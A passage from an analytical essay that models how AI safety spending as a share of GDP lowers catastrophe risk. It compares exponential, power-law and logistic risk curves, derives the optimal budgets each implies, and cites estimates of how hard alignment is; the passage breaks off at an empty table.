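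Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they chose their constant-elasticity functions for clarity. They derive an exponential function from a better-founded argument, which applies the earlier reasoning about layered safeguards to each unit of consumption separately. The hazard then falls exponentially with the amount of safety goods per unit of consumption. With the growth rate and preferences from their simulation, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year under this function, compared with 0.4% under the constant-elasticity one.

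In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which rate of technological growth would minimise the risk. They seem to have kept the form of the curve, since Growiec and Prettner note that the 2025 version, like the 2024 paper, has a power of x in place of safety goods.

### A power law from averaging exponentials

A power law can also arise when the risk falls exponentially with spending but nobody knows the rate of decline, a. Expected welfare is linear in the probability of catastrophe, so a country that has to fix its budget in advance should use the average of the possible curves, weighted by their probabilities.

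A gamma distribution is a convenient description of this uncertainty, because it allows only positive rates and can give some weight to rates many times the average. Its density is proportional to a^(n − 1) × e^(−ba), where n sets the shape and b the scale, and its average is n/b. Multiplying the density by e^(−as) replaces b with b + s in the exponent and changes nothing else. The average of e^(−as) is therefore

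(b/(b + s))^n = (1 + s/b)^(−n).

The result is a shifted power law,

R(s) = A × (1 + s/b)^(−n),

where A is the risk with no spending. Its elasticity is

η = n × s/(b + s).

The elasticity grows in proportion to spending while spending is far below b, as on an exponential curve, and levels off at n when spending is far above b, as on a power law.

As spending rises, the risk mostly disappears in the cases where spending works well, so more of the remaining risk comes from the cases where it works badly. In the search story, the formula implies that after a country has spent s without success, its best estimate of a falls from n/b to n/(b + s).

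The standard deviation of a is 1/√n times its average, so when n is large, the country is nearly certain how well spending works. The curves below all have a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01 when spending is 0.1% of GDP.

| Curve | n | b (% of GDP) | Average rate of decline | Risk at 20% of GDP (%) | Elasticity at 20% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | infinite | infinite | 10 | 0.14 | 2.00 |
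| Shifted, little uncertainty | 10 | 99.9 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 1.67 |
| Shifted, wide uncertainty | 1 | 9.9 | 10.1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Shifted, extreme uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Pure power law | 0.01 | 0 | infinite | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The average rate of decline is nearly the same in the first four rows, but the risk at 20% of GDP differs by a factor of more than five. Two people can agree on how productive safety spending is likely to be and still extrapolate very differently because one is less sure.

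The gamma distribution is chosen for convenience, and other distributions give other curves. For example, Jones's curve with a floor is the average when spending works at the rate α with probability φ and does nothing with probability 1 − φ. A country that thinks spending might be useless should therefore model its expected risk with a floor, even if it believes that spending would remove all of the risk if it works.

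### The pure power law at very low and very high spending

Under a pure power law, the risk goes to infinity as spending approaches zero, but a probability cannot exceed one. This hardly matters in practice with an elasticity of 0.01, because the formula gives a risk of only 1.27% even at a budget of one dollar a year for the whole United States. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, the formula fails at budgets below $3.1 million, where it gives a risk above 100%.

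A small shift, b, fixes the formula in either case. In the running example, setting b to a millionth of GDP, or about $31 million, limits the risk at zero spending to 1.07% and leaves the optimal budget almost unchanged.

The infinitely productive first dollar has a bigger effect on policy, because it means that spending nothing is never optimal on a pure power law, however small the risk or the value of survival. The optimal budget was zero in a third of Jones's simulation runs, but with this curve it could not have been zero in any of them. The shift makes the first dollar's effect finite, so a budget of zero can be optimal if b is large enough.

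A fair criticism is that the curve is too pessimistic at high spending. Raising spending a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10% of GDP, lowers the risk by only 4.5%. Spending the entire GDP would lower it by 6.7%, and halving the risk would take 2^100 times the present budget. One reply is that the low elasticity causes these small reductions. At an elasticity of 0.1, a hundredfold increase removes 37% of the risk, and at 0.5 it removes 90%.

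That reply works only if the elasticity is constant. On a shifted power law, an elasticity of 0.01 at today's budget may just mean that the budget is small compared with the shift b. The measurement fits n = 0.01 with no shift and n = 1 with a shift of 9.9% of GDP equally well.

Past spending reduced the risk more under a pure power law than under an exponential. If the country cut its budget by 99%, the risk would rise from 1% to 1.05% on the power law but only to 1.01% on the exponential. The power law implies that the early money did far more good per dollar than the latest money does.

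Whether that is plausible depends on why we chose a power law. An exact count of the safety measures in the price-list story also gives a shifted power law, where b is the cost of the cheapest measure times the number of measures per e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in cost. If prices start at $1 million and there are two dozen measures for each tenfold increase in cost, b is about $10 million. A country that spends $31 billion is far past that point, so its elasticity will stay near 0.01 however much more it spends. If the power law instead reflects uncertainty about how well spending works, b can easily be 10% of GDP. The same country is then still at the start of the curve, and its elasticity would rise to 0.67 if it spent 20% of GDP.

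## Logistic curves: little effect until spending nears the amount the problem requires

On an exponential or power-law curve, no dollar removes more risk than the dollar before it. On a logistic curve, the early dollars are weak and the later ones do most of the work, up to a point. Its formula is

R(s) = A/(1 + e^(k(s − m))),

where m now stands for the midpoint, the safety share at which the risk has fallen to half of A. The steepness, k, sets how suddenly the risk falls: it drops from 90% of A to 10% of A over a range of spending 4.4/k wide. Well below the midpoint the risk stays close to A. Well above it, the curve turns into an exponential with a rate of decline of k.

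Differentiating gives the elasticity,

η = k × s/(1 + e^(−k(s − m))),

which is close to zero far below the midpoint and equals k × m/2 at the midpoint. Take a midpoint of 5% of GDP and a steepness of 200. When safety spending is 0.1% of GDP, raising it by 1% lowers the risk by a relative 0.00001%. At the midpoint, the same 1% rise lowers it by about 5%. A country on this curve could spend for years without any visible benefit and wrongly conclude that safety work is useless.

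### A problem that needs an unknown amount of work

The best case for a logistic curve treats AI safety as one problem that takes a definite but unknown amount of work, D. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is A if spending falls short of D and zero once it reaches D. Then

R(s) = A × P(D > s),

and the risk curve simply describes what people believe about D. The Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes this model of success in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He has in mind one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. The true curve is a cliff, but nobody knows where the cliff is, so the expected curve slopes. If beliefs about D cluster around some amount m, the slope is S-shaped, and a logistic distribution gives exactly the formula above.

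If the next unit of spending always has the same chance of solving the problem, the curve is instead exponential, as in the search story. Cotton-Barratt argues that someone who knows nothing about the scale of D should use a Pareto distribution, in which that chance falls in inverse proportion to the spending so far. This gives a pure power law whose elasticity is the distribution's shape parameter. Uncertainty about D therefore supports an S-shaped curve only if there is some reason to expect D to be near a particular figure.

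Cotton-Barratt describes one such reason. A project may combine a task of unknown difficulty with repetitive work whose cost is known. D is then at least the known cost and may cluster just above it. Large jobs made of many similar parts are also easier to predict. It is hard to say how long two pages of proofreading will take, but differences between pages largely cancel out over a 100,000-word book. If making AI safe takes thousands of tests and repairs, the total cost might be fairly predictable even though the cost of any single repair is not. However, one sub-question may account for almost all of the difficulty, as he warns about research in general.

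The S-shape also requires that the parts be of little use until all of them are finished. If each solved problem lowers the risk on its own, the early money does the most good. Cotton-Barratt argues in *Areas of endeavour* that a field with many separate problems gets roughly the same benefit from each doubling of its resources. In one of his spreadsheet examples, 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the last, and researchers work on all of them in parallel. An extra unit of work after 1,000 units returns about a quarter as much as one after 200. He expects the rule to break down near the beginning or end of a field, so a very young field might still have a slow start.

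Difficulty may also affect the rate of success instead of setting a threshold. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a problem-solver who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches that may be good or bad. Effort on a good approach succeeds at a rate that depends on the problem's unknown difficulty. After a failure, the problem-solver cannot tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard, and the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If we leave out the search and keep only the unknown rate, the risk curve is an average of exponentials, which has no flat start.

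### Estimates of how hard alignment is

Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is the part of AI safety that most resembles a single problem. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how difficult it might be, from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (a famous open problem in mathematics) to impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, puts rough numbers on the scale, estimating that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. It estimates that alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a central estimate of 10,000.

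These estimates came largely from language models and could easily be several times too high or too low. They imply that alignment, if its difficulty is somewhere between that of steam-engine safety and Apollo, needs between 1.5 and 350 times the work already done. That range is too wide to locate the curve's midpoint. The essay also gives a narrower guess that the work is 10% to 20% done, which would put the requirement at five to ten times the effort so far. Someone who trusted that guess would have good reason to use an S-shaped curve. But the essay also allows that alignment may need a scientific breakthrough that more people and money would not readily produce.

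Researchers disagree about how close alignment is to being solved. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But Jan Leike of Anthropic says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models are not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but still regards overseeing systems smarter than humans as the crucial problem, which nobody has yet faced.

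Olah's sketch of opinion at Anthropic on how hard alignment is has its main peak between the steam engine and Apollo and a smaller one near impossible. Averaging risk curves over such opinions would produce a more complicated shape than one smooth S. If D, the spending the problem requires, is either close to present spending or far above it, the expected risk falls in two steps with a plateau between them. If alignment may be impossible, the curve also needs a floor below which spending cannot reduce the risk.

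A large overall effect of effort would not show that the risk curve is S-shaped. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in his most favourable plan and 75% when there is almost no dedicated effort. A logistic curve, an exponential or a power law could each fit those two points. His plans differ in political will as well as money, so they cannot be converted into safety shares.

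Even a reliable count of person-years would be hard to convert into a share of GDP. Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, while 2% of United States GDP for ten years is about $6.2 trillion, 31 times as much. AI companies also hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment work, which could make a person-year of research far cheaper. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that this plan applies untried methods to a problem of unknown difficulty.

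### Two logistic curves through one point

The calibration point leaves one of the logistic's three parameters free, so suppose we set the midpoint at 2% of GDP by assumption. The elasticity condition becomes

0.001 × k/(1 + e^(0.019k)) = 0.01,

and two values of k solve it, about 26.6 and 131. The present risk of 1% then fixes A at 1.60% for the gentle curve and 1.08% for the steep one.

There are two solutions because the curve's slope today can be small for two reasons. The risk may fall slowly at every level of spending, as on the gentle curve, where an extra dollar at the midpoint removes only 7% more risk than an extra dollar does now. Or the fall may have hardly begun, as on the steep curve, where an extra dollar at the midpoint removes 3.6 times as much risk as one does now. The table gives the catastrophe risk, in percent, on four matched curves.

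| Safety share (% of GDP) | Power law | Exponential | Logistic, k = 26.6 | Logistic, k = 131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.17 | under 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

With W = 122, the optimal budget is 15.4% of GDP on the gentle curve and 5.8% on the steep one, even though both curves have the same midpoint, present risk and elasticity.

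The gentle curve represents a threshold poorly. A logistic distribution has no lower limit, so it always gives some probability to a requirement below zero, which would mean the problem gets solved without any spending. That probability is a tolerable 7% on the steep curve but 37% on the gentle one. A modeller who chose the logistic to represent an unknown amount of required work should therefore prefer the steep curve and its smaller budget.

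### How far away the midpoint can be

The two local facts do limit the midpoint. Write d for its distance from present spending, m − s0, and x for k × d. The elasticity at the calibration point is then

η = (s0/d) × x/(1 + e^x).

The last factor is small when x is small, because the curve is gentle everywhere, and small again when x is large, because the steep part is too far off to have any effect yet. It peaks at x = 1.28, where it equals 0.278. Whatever the steepness, therefore,

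η ≤ 0.278 × s0/(m − s0).

With an elasticity of 0.01 at present spending of 0.1% of GDP, the midpoint can be at most about 2.9% of GDP, or roughly $900 billion a year for the United States. If the risk curve is logistic, a visible response to spending today is evidence that the steep part is not far above the present budget.

The upper limit on the midpoint depends heavily on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.1 would lower it to 0.38% of GDP, and one of 0.001 would raise it to 28%. An elasticity of zero would remove the limit, because a requirement far enough above current spending has no detectable effect on the present slope. A floor on the risk lowers the limit, because spending can reduce only the part above the floor. If half of the present risk is above the floor, the midpoint can be at most 1.5% of GDP.

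A more serious weakness is that the measured elasticity may reflect a different problem from the one that causes most of the risk. Suppose that a tenth of the risk comes from faults in present systems and falls exponentially with spending at a rate of 100. The other nine tenths depend on controlling superhuman AI and follow a steep logistic curve with a midpoint at 10% of GDP. The elasticity today is still 0.01, but all of it comes from fixing present systems. Leike's remark about easy mode describes much the same situation. A government could then learn very little from success with present models about the cost of controlling superhuman AI.

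### The logistic on a log scale

One can remove the negative requirements by measuring spending in multiples of the midpoint:

R(s) = A/(1 + (s/m)^p).

This log-logistic curve has an elasticity of p/(1 + (m/s)^p). If p is above 1, the curve starts flat at a risk of A. When spending is far above the midpoint, the curve approaches a power law with an elasticity of p, so the remaining risk is much harder to remove than on the plain logistic.

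With a midpoint of 2% of GDP, two curves again fit the running example. One has a p of 0.02 and is almost the same as the pure power law. The other has a p of 1.72, and its risk is 0.50% when spending is 2% of GDP, 0.17% at 5% and 0.02% at 20%. At 5% of GDP, the steep plain logistic leaves only about an eighth as much risk as the second curve.

The limit on the midpoint also loosens. When p is 1, the formula is one of the shifted power laws from the previous section, with a midpoint of 9.9% of GDP. A log-logistic curve starts flat only if p is above 1, and its midpoint must then be below 9.9% of GDP to give an elasticity of 0.01. When p is below 1, the midpoint can exceed GDP, but the first dollars are then the most productive.

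On a log scale, an S-shaped curve also assumes some knowledge of how much spending the problem requires. With p above 1, the distribution assigns a probability of more than 52% to a single tenfold range of requirements. Cotton-Barratt suggests that a problem counts as one of unknown difficulty if no tenfold range has a probability above 30%. Meeting that standard requires p below about 0.54, but the curve starts flat only when p is above 1. Someone who cannot say how hard alignment is to within a factor of ten should therefore not use an S-shaped curve, at least within this family. The steep plain logistic assumes even more knowledge, assigning a probability of 86% to a requirement between 0.5% and 5% of GDP.

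Even if the probability of success is S-shaped in the work accomplished, it may not be S-shaped in the money spent. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculate how a group of philanthropic funders should spread their spending over time. The probability of success in their model is an S-shaped function of preparedness, which combines research with influence over AI developers. They find that rich funders should move to the steep middle of the curve right away, while poorer ones should save until they can reach it. But in their table of results for starting funds from $4 million to $40 billion, each additional dollar adds less to the funders' objective than the one before. Going from $2 billion to $4 billion raises it from 0.219 to 0.317, and another $2 billion raises it only to 0.386. This is probably because their model also has diminishing returns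 in turning money into research and influence, which offset the increasing returns in the early part of the S.

If the risk curve is still S-shaped when plotted against spending, a budget that satisfies the first-order condition can be the wrong one. Returns increase below the midpoint, so a country that stops when the next dollar fails to pay for itself may stop too soon. With the steep logistic and a W of 9, another dollar of safety at 0.1% of GDP is worth only 90 cents, which seems to be a reason to cut the budget to zero. The first-order condition holds at 0.2% of GDP and again at 3.7%, but the lower budget is a local minimum of welfare and the higher one is the best available. Spending 3.7% of GDP beats spending nothing by the equivalent of about 4% of the period's consumption. A country can find the best budget by calculating total welfare at zero and at every budget that satisfies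 the condition, then choosing the budget with the highest welfare.

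## Budgets and welfare under matched curves

Five curves matched to the running example (a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01 at 0.1% of GDP) are enough to show how far the budgets can diverge:

- exponential: R(s) = 1.01% × e^(−10s)
- exponential with a floor: R(s) = 0.5% + 0.51% × e^(−20s)
- power law: R(s) = 1% × (s/0.001)^(−0.01)
- gentle logistic: R(s) = 1.60%/(1 + e^(26.6(s − 0.02)))
- steep logistic: R(s) = 1.08%/(1 + e^(131(s − 0.02)))

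The curve with a floor assumes that spending cannot reduce the risk below half its present level, and both logistics assume a midpoint of 2% of GDP. If the country raised its safety spending by a tenth, the new risk would be 0.9990% under all five curves.

### Solving for the budgets

Each budget comes from the first-order condition,

(1 − s)^(−2) = −R′(s) × W.

Take the exponential with W = 122. Its slope is

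−R′(s) = 10 × 1.01% × e^(−10s) = 0.101 × e^(−10s),

and multiplying by 122 turns the condition into

(1 − s)^(−2) = 12.32 × e^(−10s).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

−2 × ln(1 − s) = 2.511 − 10s,

which rearranges to

s = 0.2511 + 0.2 × ln(1 − s).

The safety share still appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve for it by iteration. A starting guess of 20% gives 20.65%, which in turn gives 20.49%, then 20.53%, and the values settle at 20.5% of GDP. The remaining risk is 1.01% × e^(−2.05), or 0.13%.

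Jones avoids the guessing with an approximation that replaces e^(as) with 1 + as and ignores the fact that each further cut in consumption lowers welfare by more. This works tolerably for small budgets, but in his baseline it gives 40% of GDP where the exact answer is 15.8%, and he warns that it is not valid there. In the running example it would give 113% of GDP.

The power law goes the same way. Its condition in logarithms is

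1.01 × ln(s/0.001) − 2 × ln(1 − s) = ln(12.2),

and the solution is 1.16% of GDP. The slope of a logistic curve is k × R × (1 − R/A), where A is the height of the curve and k its steepness, and the condition can hold at more than one budget. With W at 122 or 12.2, however, the first dollar already pays for itself on both logistics, so each has only one solution.

The table gives the results at both benefit scales. W = 122 matches Jones's published numbers, and W = 12.2 assumes the country pays for safety in all ten years. Budgets are in percent of GDP, remaining risks in percent, and welfare gains in years of consumption compared with keeping spending at 0.1% of GDP.

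| Curve | Budget, W = 122 | Remaining risk | Welfare gain | Budget, W = 12.2 | Remaining risk | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 20.5 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| Exponential with a floor | 11.4 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Power law | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| Gentle logistic | 15.4 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Steep logistic | 5.8 | 0.007 | 1.15 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

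With W = 122, the exponential and the power law still give the most extreme budgets, which differ by a factor of almost 18. A more cautious value of survival, W = 12.2, shrinks every budget but widens the spread to a factor of 41. For the United States, the budgets at this value run from about $38 billion a year on the power law to about $1.6 trillion on the gentle logistic.

### The order of the curves depends on the stakes

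The exponential curve gives the largest budget when W is 122 but the third largest when W is 12.2. As W falls, the gentle logistic overtakes it when W is about 37, where both give a budget of 10.8% of GDP. The steep logistic overtakes it when W is about 16.5, where both give 4.3%.

The optimal budget depends on how long each curve's slope stays above the level at which more spending is worth its cost. With W = 12.2, another 1% of GDP has to remove roughly 0.085 percentage points of risk. The exponential's slope starts only a little above that level, at about 0.1, and declines from the first dollar. The logistics get steeper until spending reaches 2% of GDP, so they stay above the level for longer. With W = 122, removing about 0.01 percentage points is enough. Because the exponential's slope declines slowly, it stays above this lower level long after the steep logistic has removed nearly all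 the risk it can.

The power law implies the smallest budget at both scales, but a slightly lower W would change that too. If W is 9, about a quarter below the cautious value, three of the curves imply a budget of zero. On the exponential, with or without a floor, the first dollar no longer pays for itself, and on the gentle logistic no amount of spending recovers its cost. The power law still implies 0.09% of GDP, because the first dollars spent reduce risk so much, and the steep logistic implies 3.7%. Choosing the exponential over the power law therefore does not always lead to a larger budget.

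The budgets also respond very differently to a change in the value of survival. This matters for arguments like the one in *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay takes 1.8% of GDP, the result of Jones's rough calculation, as a possible selfish baseline. It then adds a modest concern for other people, inferred from countries' foreign aid spending, and finds that this more than doubles the optimal budget.

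How much a larger value of survival, W, raises the budget depends on the curve. Doubling W from 122 to 244 nearly doubles the budget on the power law, from 1.2% to 2.3% of GDP. On the exponential, the budget rises from 20.5% to 26.0%, and on the steep logistic only from 5.8% to 6.3%. For someone who believes in a steep threshold, its location matters most, and they can almost ignore the argument about how much to value future generations, at least once W is high enough to justify reaching the threshold.

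### A smaller budget can remove more risk

With W = 122, the optimal budget under the steep logistic is little more than a third of that under the gentle one, yet the remaining risk is a sixth as large. Once spending is well past the midpoint, each further 1% of GDP removes about 73% of the remaining risk on the steep curve and 23% on the gentle one. On the steep curve, the country stops at 5.8% of GDP because the remaining risk is only 0.007%, and removing all of it would be worth less than 1% of a year's consumption.

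Under the power law, the country stops spending at 1.2% of GDP for the opposite reason. Nearly all of the risk remains, but more money would barely reduce it. A small optimal budget can therefore mean either that the problem is cheap to solve or that it is almost impossible to solve with money, and the budget alone does not show which.

The midpoint of 2% of GDP is an assumption, and other midpoints fit the calibration point equally well. With a midpoint of 1%, the optimal budget rises to 16.6% of GDP on the gentle curve (at W = 122) and falls to 2.5% on the steep one. Raising the midpoint brings the two curves closer until they merge at about 2.9% of GDP, the highest midpoint the elasticity allows, where the optimal budget is 11.6%. Choosing the logistic family therefore narrows down the optimal budget less than choosing the exponential or the power law does.

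### What the optimal budgets are worth

Since utility is a constant minus 1/c, and consumption, c, is 1 − s, the welfare gain from moving to a budget s is

W × (R(s0) − R(s)) − (1/(1 − s) − 1/(1 − s0)).

The first term is the value of the risk removed, and the second is the loss from the consumption given up. On the steep logistic with W = 122, the first term is 122 × (1% − 0.007%), or 1.21. The second term is 1/0.942 − 1/0.999, or 0.06. The difference is 1.15 years of consumption.

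With W = 12.2, the same formula gives the gain in decades of consumption, because the unit is now a whole decade's income. Multiplying by ten converts both columns of the table to years.

When W = 122, removing the entire 1% risk at no cost would be worth 1.22 years of consumption. The gain under the steep logistic is close to that limit. At consumption of $56,000 per person, it is about $64,000 per American, compared with $45,000 under the exponential and roughly $1,000 under the power law.

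The costs differ less across the curves than the benefits do. For each dollar of consumption the country gives up, it gains safety worth about $20 on the steep logistic, $4 on the exponential and $2.70 on the power law. These are averages over the whole increase in spending, and on every curve the last dollar just breaks even.

If the pure power law is true, getting the budget right hardly matters in absolute terms. Raising it more than tenfold, from 0.1% to 1.2% of GDP, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.98%. The country would do about as well by leaving its budget alone as by following the best advice an economist could give. (How much it loses by following advice that suits another curve is a separate question, to which the answer can be a great deal.)

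At the lower benefit scale, the exponential also gives little reason to act. The United States would add about $500 billion a year to its safety spending, and the benefits would exceed the costs by only a tenth, a gain of about $1,000 per person over the decade. The gain is still 0.72 years of consumption, or about $40,000 per person, on the steep logistic, and $5,000 per person on the gentle logistic. With W = 12.2 and a risk of 1%, a strong case for a budget of several percent of GDP depends on something like a steep threshold that spending can reach. The exponential can justify spending more than today, but a modest error in the estimated risk would turn its small gain into a loss.

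### Between the power law and the exponential

The budget of 1.2% looks like the natural verdict of a power law, but it belongs to the pure form. Averaging exponentials over an uncertain rate of decline produced the shifted power law,

R(s) = A × (1 + s/b)^(−n),

where the elasticity starts near zero and levels off at the tail exponent, n. To have an elasticity of 0.01 at the calibration point, the curve needs a shift of

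b = s0 × (100n − 1).

The first-order condition becomes

(1 − s)^(−2) = 0.1 × W × ((b + s)/(b + s0))^(−(n + 1)).

When n = 1, the equation has an exact solution. Taking square roots makes it linear in s, and with W = 122 the optimal budget is 18.5% of GDP. The table gives the budgets, remaining risks and welfare gains across the family of curves, with the gains again in years of consumption.

| Tail exponent, n | Shift, b (% of GDP) | Budget, W = 122 (% of GDP) | Remaining risk (%) | Welfare gain | Budget, W = 12.2 (% of GDP) |
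|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (pure power law) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 18.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 20.5 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| Infinite (exponential) | infinite | 20.5 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.7 |

A curve with n = 1 has a power-law tail, so at large budgets, doubling the budget removes about half of the remaining risk, as a constant elasticity of 1 implies. Yet its optimal budget is only two percentage points below the exponential's. By contrast, a shift of just 0.1% of GDP, the size of the present safety budget, raises the pure power law's optimal budget from 1.2% to 2.1%.

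This affects how to read growth models that assume constant elasticities. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a forum post about Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, calls his power-law hazard a vast simplification that might still turn out to be roughly right. A roughly right curve may be good enough for asking whether risk rises or falls over centuries of growth, but it is not good enough for setting a budget, because a curve can follow a power law at high spending and still depart from it at the low levels where researchers would take their measurement.

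Budgets also converge faster than risks along this family. Going from n = 1 to the exponential adds two percentage points to the budget but cuts the remaining risk from 0.35% to 0.13%. Two governments using different curves from this family could therefore choose nearly the same budget but expect quite different levels of remaining risk.

Gan's recent model of how an AI company divides its computing power produces another curve between the two extremes. The model multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the usual share of computing power for safety, half of the growth in S needs no dedicated computing power. The other half is proportional to the square root of that share, so quadrupling the share doubles that half. Gan describes the resulting numbers as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, and the model concerns shares of computing power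 rather than shares of GDP.

Borrowing the shape for a share of GDP gives

R(s) = A × e^(−c√s),

because the knowledge that comes free changes only the level, A. The elasticity is now half of c√s. Matching it to the running example requires c = 0.63, and the budget is then 7.8% of GDP with W = 122 and 0.15% with W = 12.2. Knowledge still reduces the risk exponentially, but diminishing returns in producing the knowledge cut the budget by more than half. A modeller who writes down e^(−S) has therefore not yet chosen an exponential risk curve in the sense that matters for the budget. That also depends on how money turns into S.

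### A spending cap that holds for some curves

Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem since 2002, when Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a firm should invest to protect a set of information. The firm compares the expected loss from a breach with the cost of making one less likely. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad classes of curve, one the shifted power law and the other exponential in spending, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

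For the exponential the cap is easy to derive. Ignore the rising cost of lost consumption, and let m be the marginal benefit ratio of the first unit of spending, a × A × W. The optimal budget is then ln(m)/a. The expected loss with no spending is A × W, which equals m/a. Dividing one by the other, the budget is a fraction

ln(m)/m

of the expected loss. This fraction is largest when m is e (about 2.7), where it equals 1/e. In the running example with W = 122, m is 12.3 and the fraction is 20%, or 17% after allowing for the rising cost of lost consumption.

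A cap of this kind would be very useful for AI because it requires an estimate of the expected loss but no knowledge of the elasticity, though it covers only some curve shapes. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently showed that the cap holds for any log-convex curve. On such a curve, each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The exponential, the exponential with a floor and the shifted power law are log-convex, but a logistic is not, because its later dollars remove a growing share.

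The logistic curves in the running example can produce budgets above the cap. With W = 12.2, the expected loss without spending is worth 12.3% of GDP, so the cap would be 4.5%, but the gentle logistic's budget is 5.0%. The steep logistic's budget is below the cap at W = 12.2 but far above it at lower stakes. It jumps from zero to 2.8% of GDP when W passes about 4, which is 70% of the expected loss at that point. The budget jumps because reaching the steep part of the curve is not worth the cost at lower W, while at higher W, stopping halfway would waste most of the money.

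A logistic is not the only curve that does this. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, disproved the conjecture that 37% is a universal limit by using curves on which a finite sum, b, buys complete security:

R(s) = A × (1 − s/b)^k for s below b, and zero from there on.

Each dollar still removes less risk in absolute terms than the one before. But the optimal investment can now reach

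((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1)

of the expected loss, which is 44% when k is 3 and approaches 50% as k falls to 2. If k falls towards 1, the curve becomes nearly a straight line down to zero and the fraction approaches 100%. Values of k at or below 2 require dropping one of Gordon and Loeb's technical conditions, the continuity of the second derivative, and Willemson sees no good reason to insist on it. For the limit of 50%, he keeps all their conditions by changing the far end of the curve so that the risk never quite reaches zero.

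The cap already appears in advice about AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to organisations that use AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. It recommends keeping spending on review staff, automatic shut-offs and record-keeping below a third of the expected harm, and treats anything more as over-insuring. That advice could be badly wrong for safeguards that achieve little until most of them are in place. It depends on Gordon and Loeb's assumptions about the curve, and Willemson found no reason to think that either of their two families of curves describes how spending reduces any real threat.

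## Why the elasticity gives the direction but not the size of the change

A country that knows its catastrophe risk and the elasticity at its present budget can tell whether a little more safety spending is worthwhile. The marginal benefit ratio, m0, depends on nothing else about the curve, so it is the same on every matched curve. With W = 122, any elasticity above 0.0008 justifies spending more, so the advice would hold even if the assumed 0.01 were twelve times too high. With W = 12.2, the threshold is 0.0082, so the advice would reverse if 0.01 were even a modest overestimate.

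The implied change can also be a cut. On Jones's baseline curve with W = 12.2, the ratio at a budget of 0.1% of GDP is 0.42. An exponential curve matched to that point implies cutting the budget to zero, while a matched power law implies cutting it to 0.04% of GDP.

The ratio reliably indicates whether the best budget is above or below the current one, as long as each dollar removes less risk than the one before it. A logistic curve doesn't meet this condition below its midpoint.

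### Curvature and the size of the step

When m0 is above one, how far the country should raise its budget depends on how quickly the next dollar loses its effect, which the curvature measures:

κ = −s × R″(s)/R′(s).

This is the percentage fall in the marginal effect of spending when spending rises by one percent. If the country raises its budget by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.11% of GDP, the effect of the next dollar falls by 9% under the power law and 0.1% under the exponential, but rises by 1% under the steep logistic.

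Curvature also describes how the elasticity itself changes. Differentiating the definition of the elasticity gives

κ = 1 + η − g,

where g is the percentage rise in the elasticity when spending rises by one percent. On a power law the elasticity is constant, so g is 0 and κ is 1.01. On an exponential the elasticity grows in proportion to spending, so g is 1 and κ is 0.01.

To turn curvature into a budget, take logarithms of the first-order condition:

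ln(−R′(s) × W) + 2 × ln(1 − s) = 0.

At the calibration point the left-hand side equals ln(m0). As spending rises, the first term falls at a rate of κ/s0 and the second at a rate of about 2, because consumption becomes more precious. If both rates stay constant, the left-hand side reaches zero after an increase in the safety share of

s0 × ln(m0)/(κ + 2 × s0).

For the exponential with W = 122, the formula gives an increase of 0.001 × 2.50/0.012, or 20.8% of GDP. Adding the present 0.1% gives a budget of 20.9%. The table compares the formula's budgets with the exact ones, all in percent of GDP.

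| Curve | κ at 0.1% of GDP | Formula, W = 122 | Exact, W = 122 | Formula, W = 12.2 | Exact, W = 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
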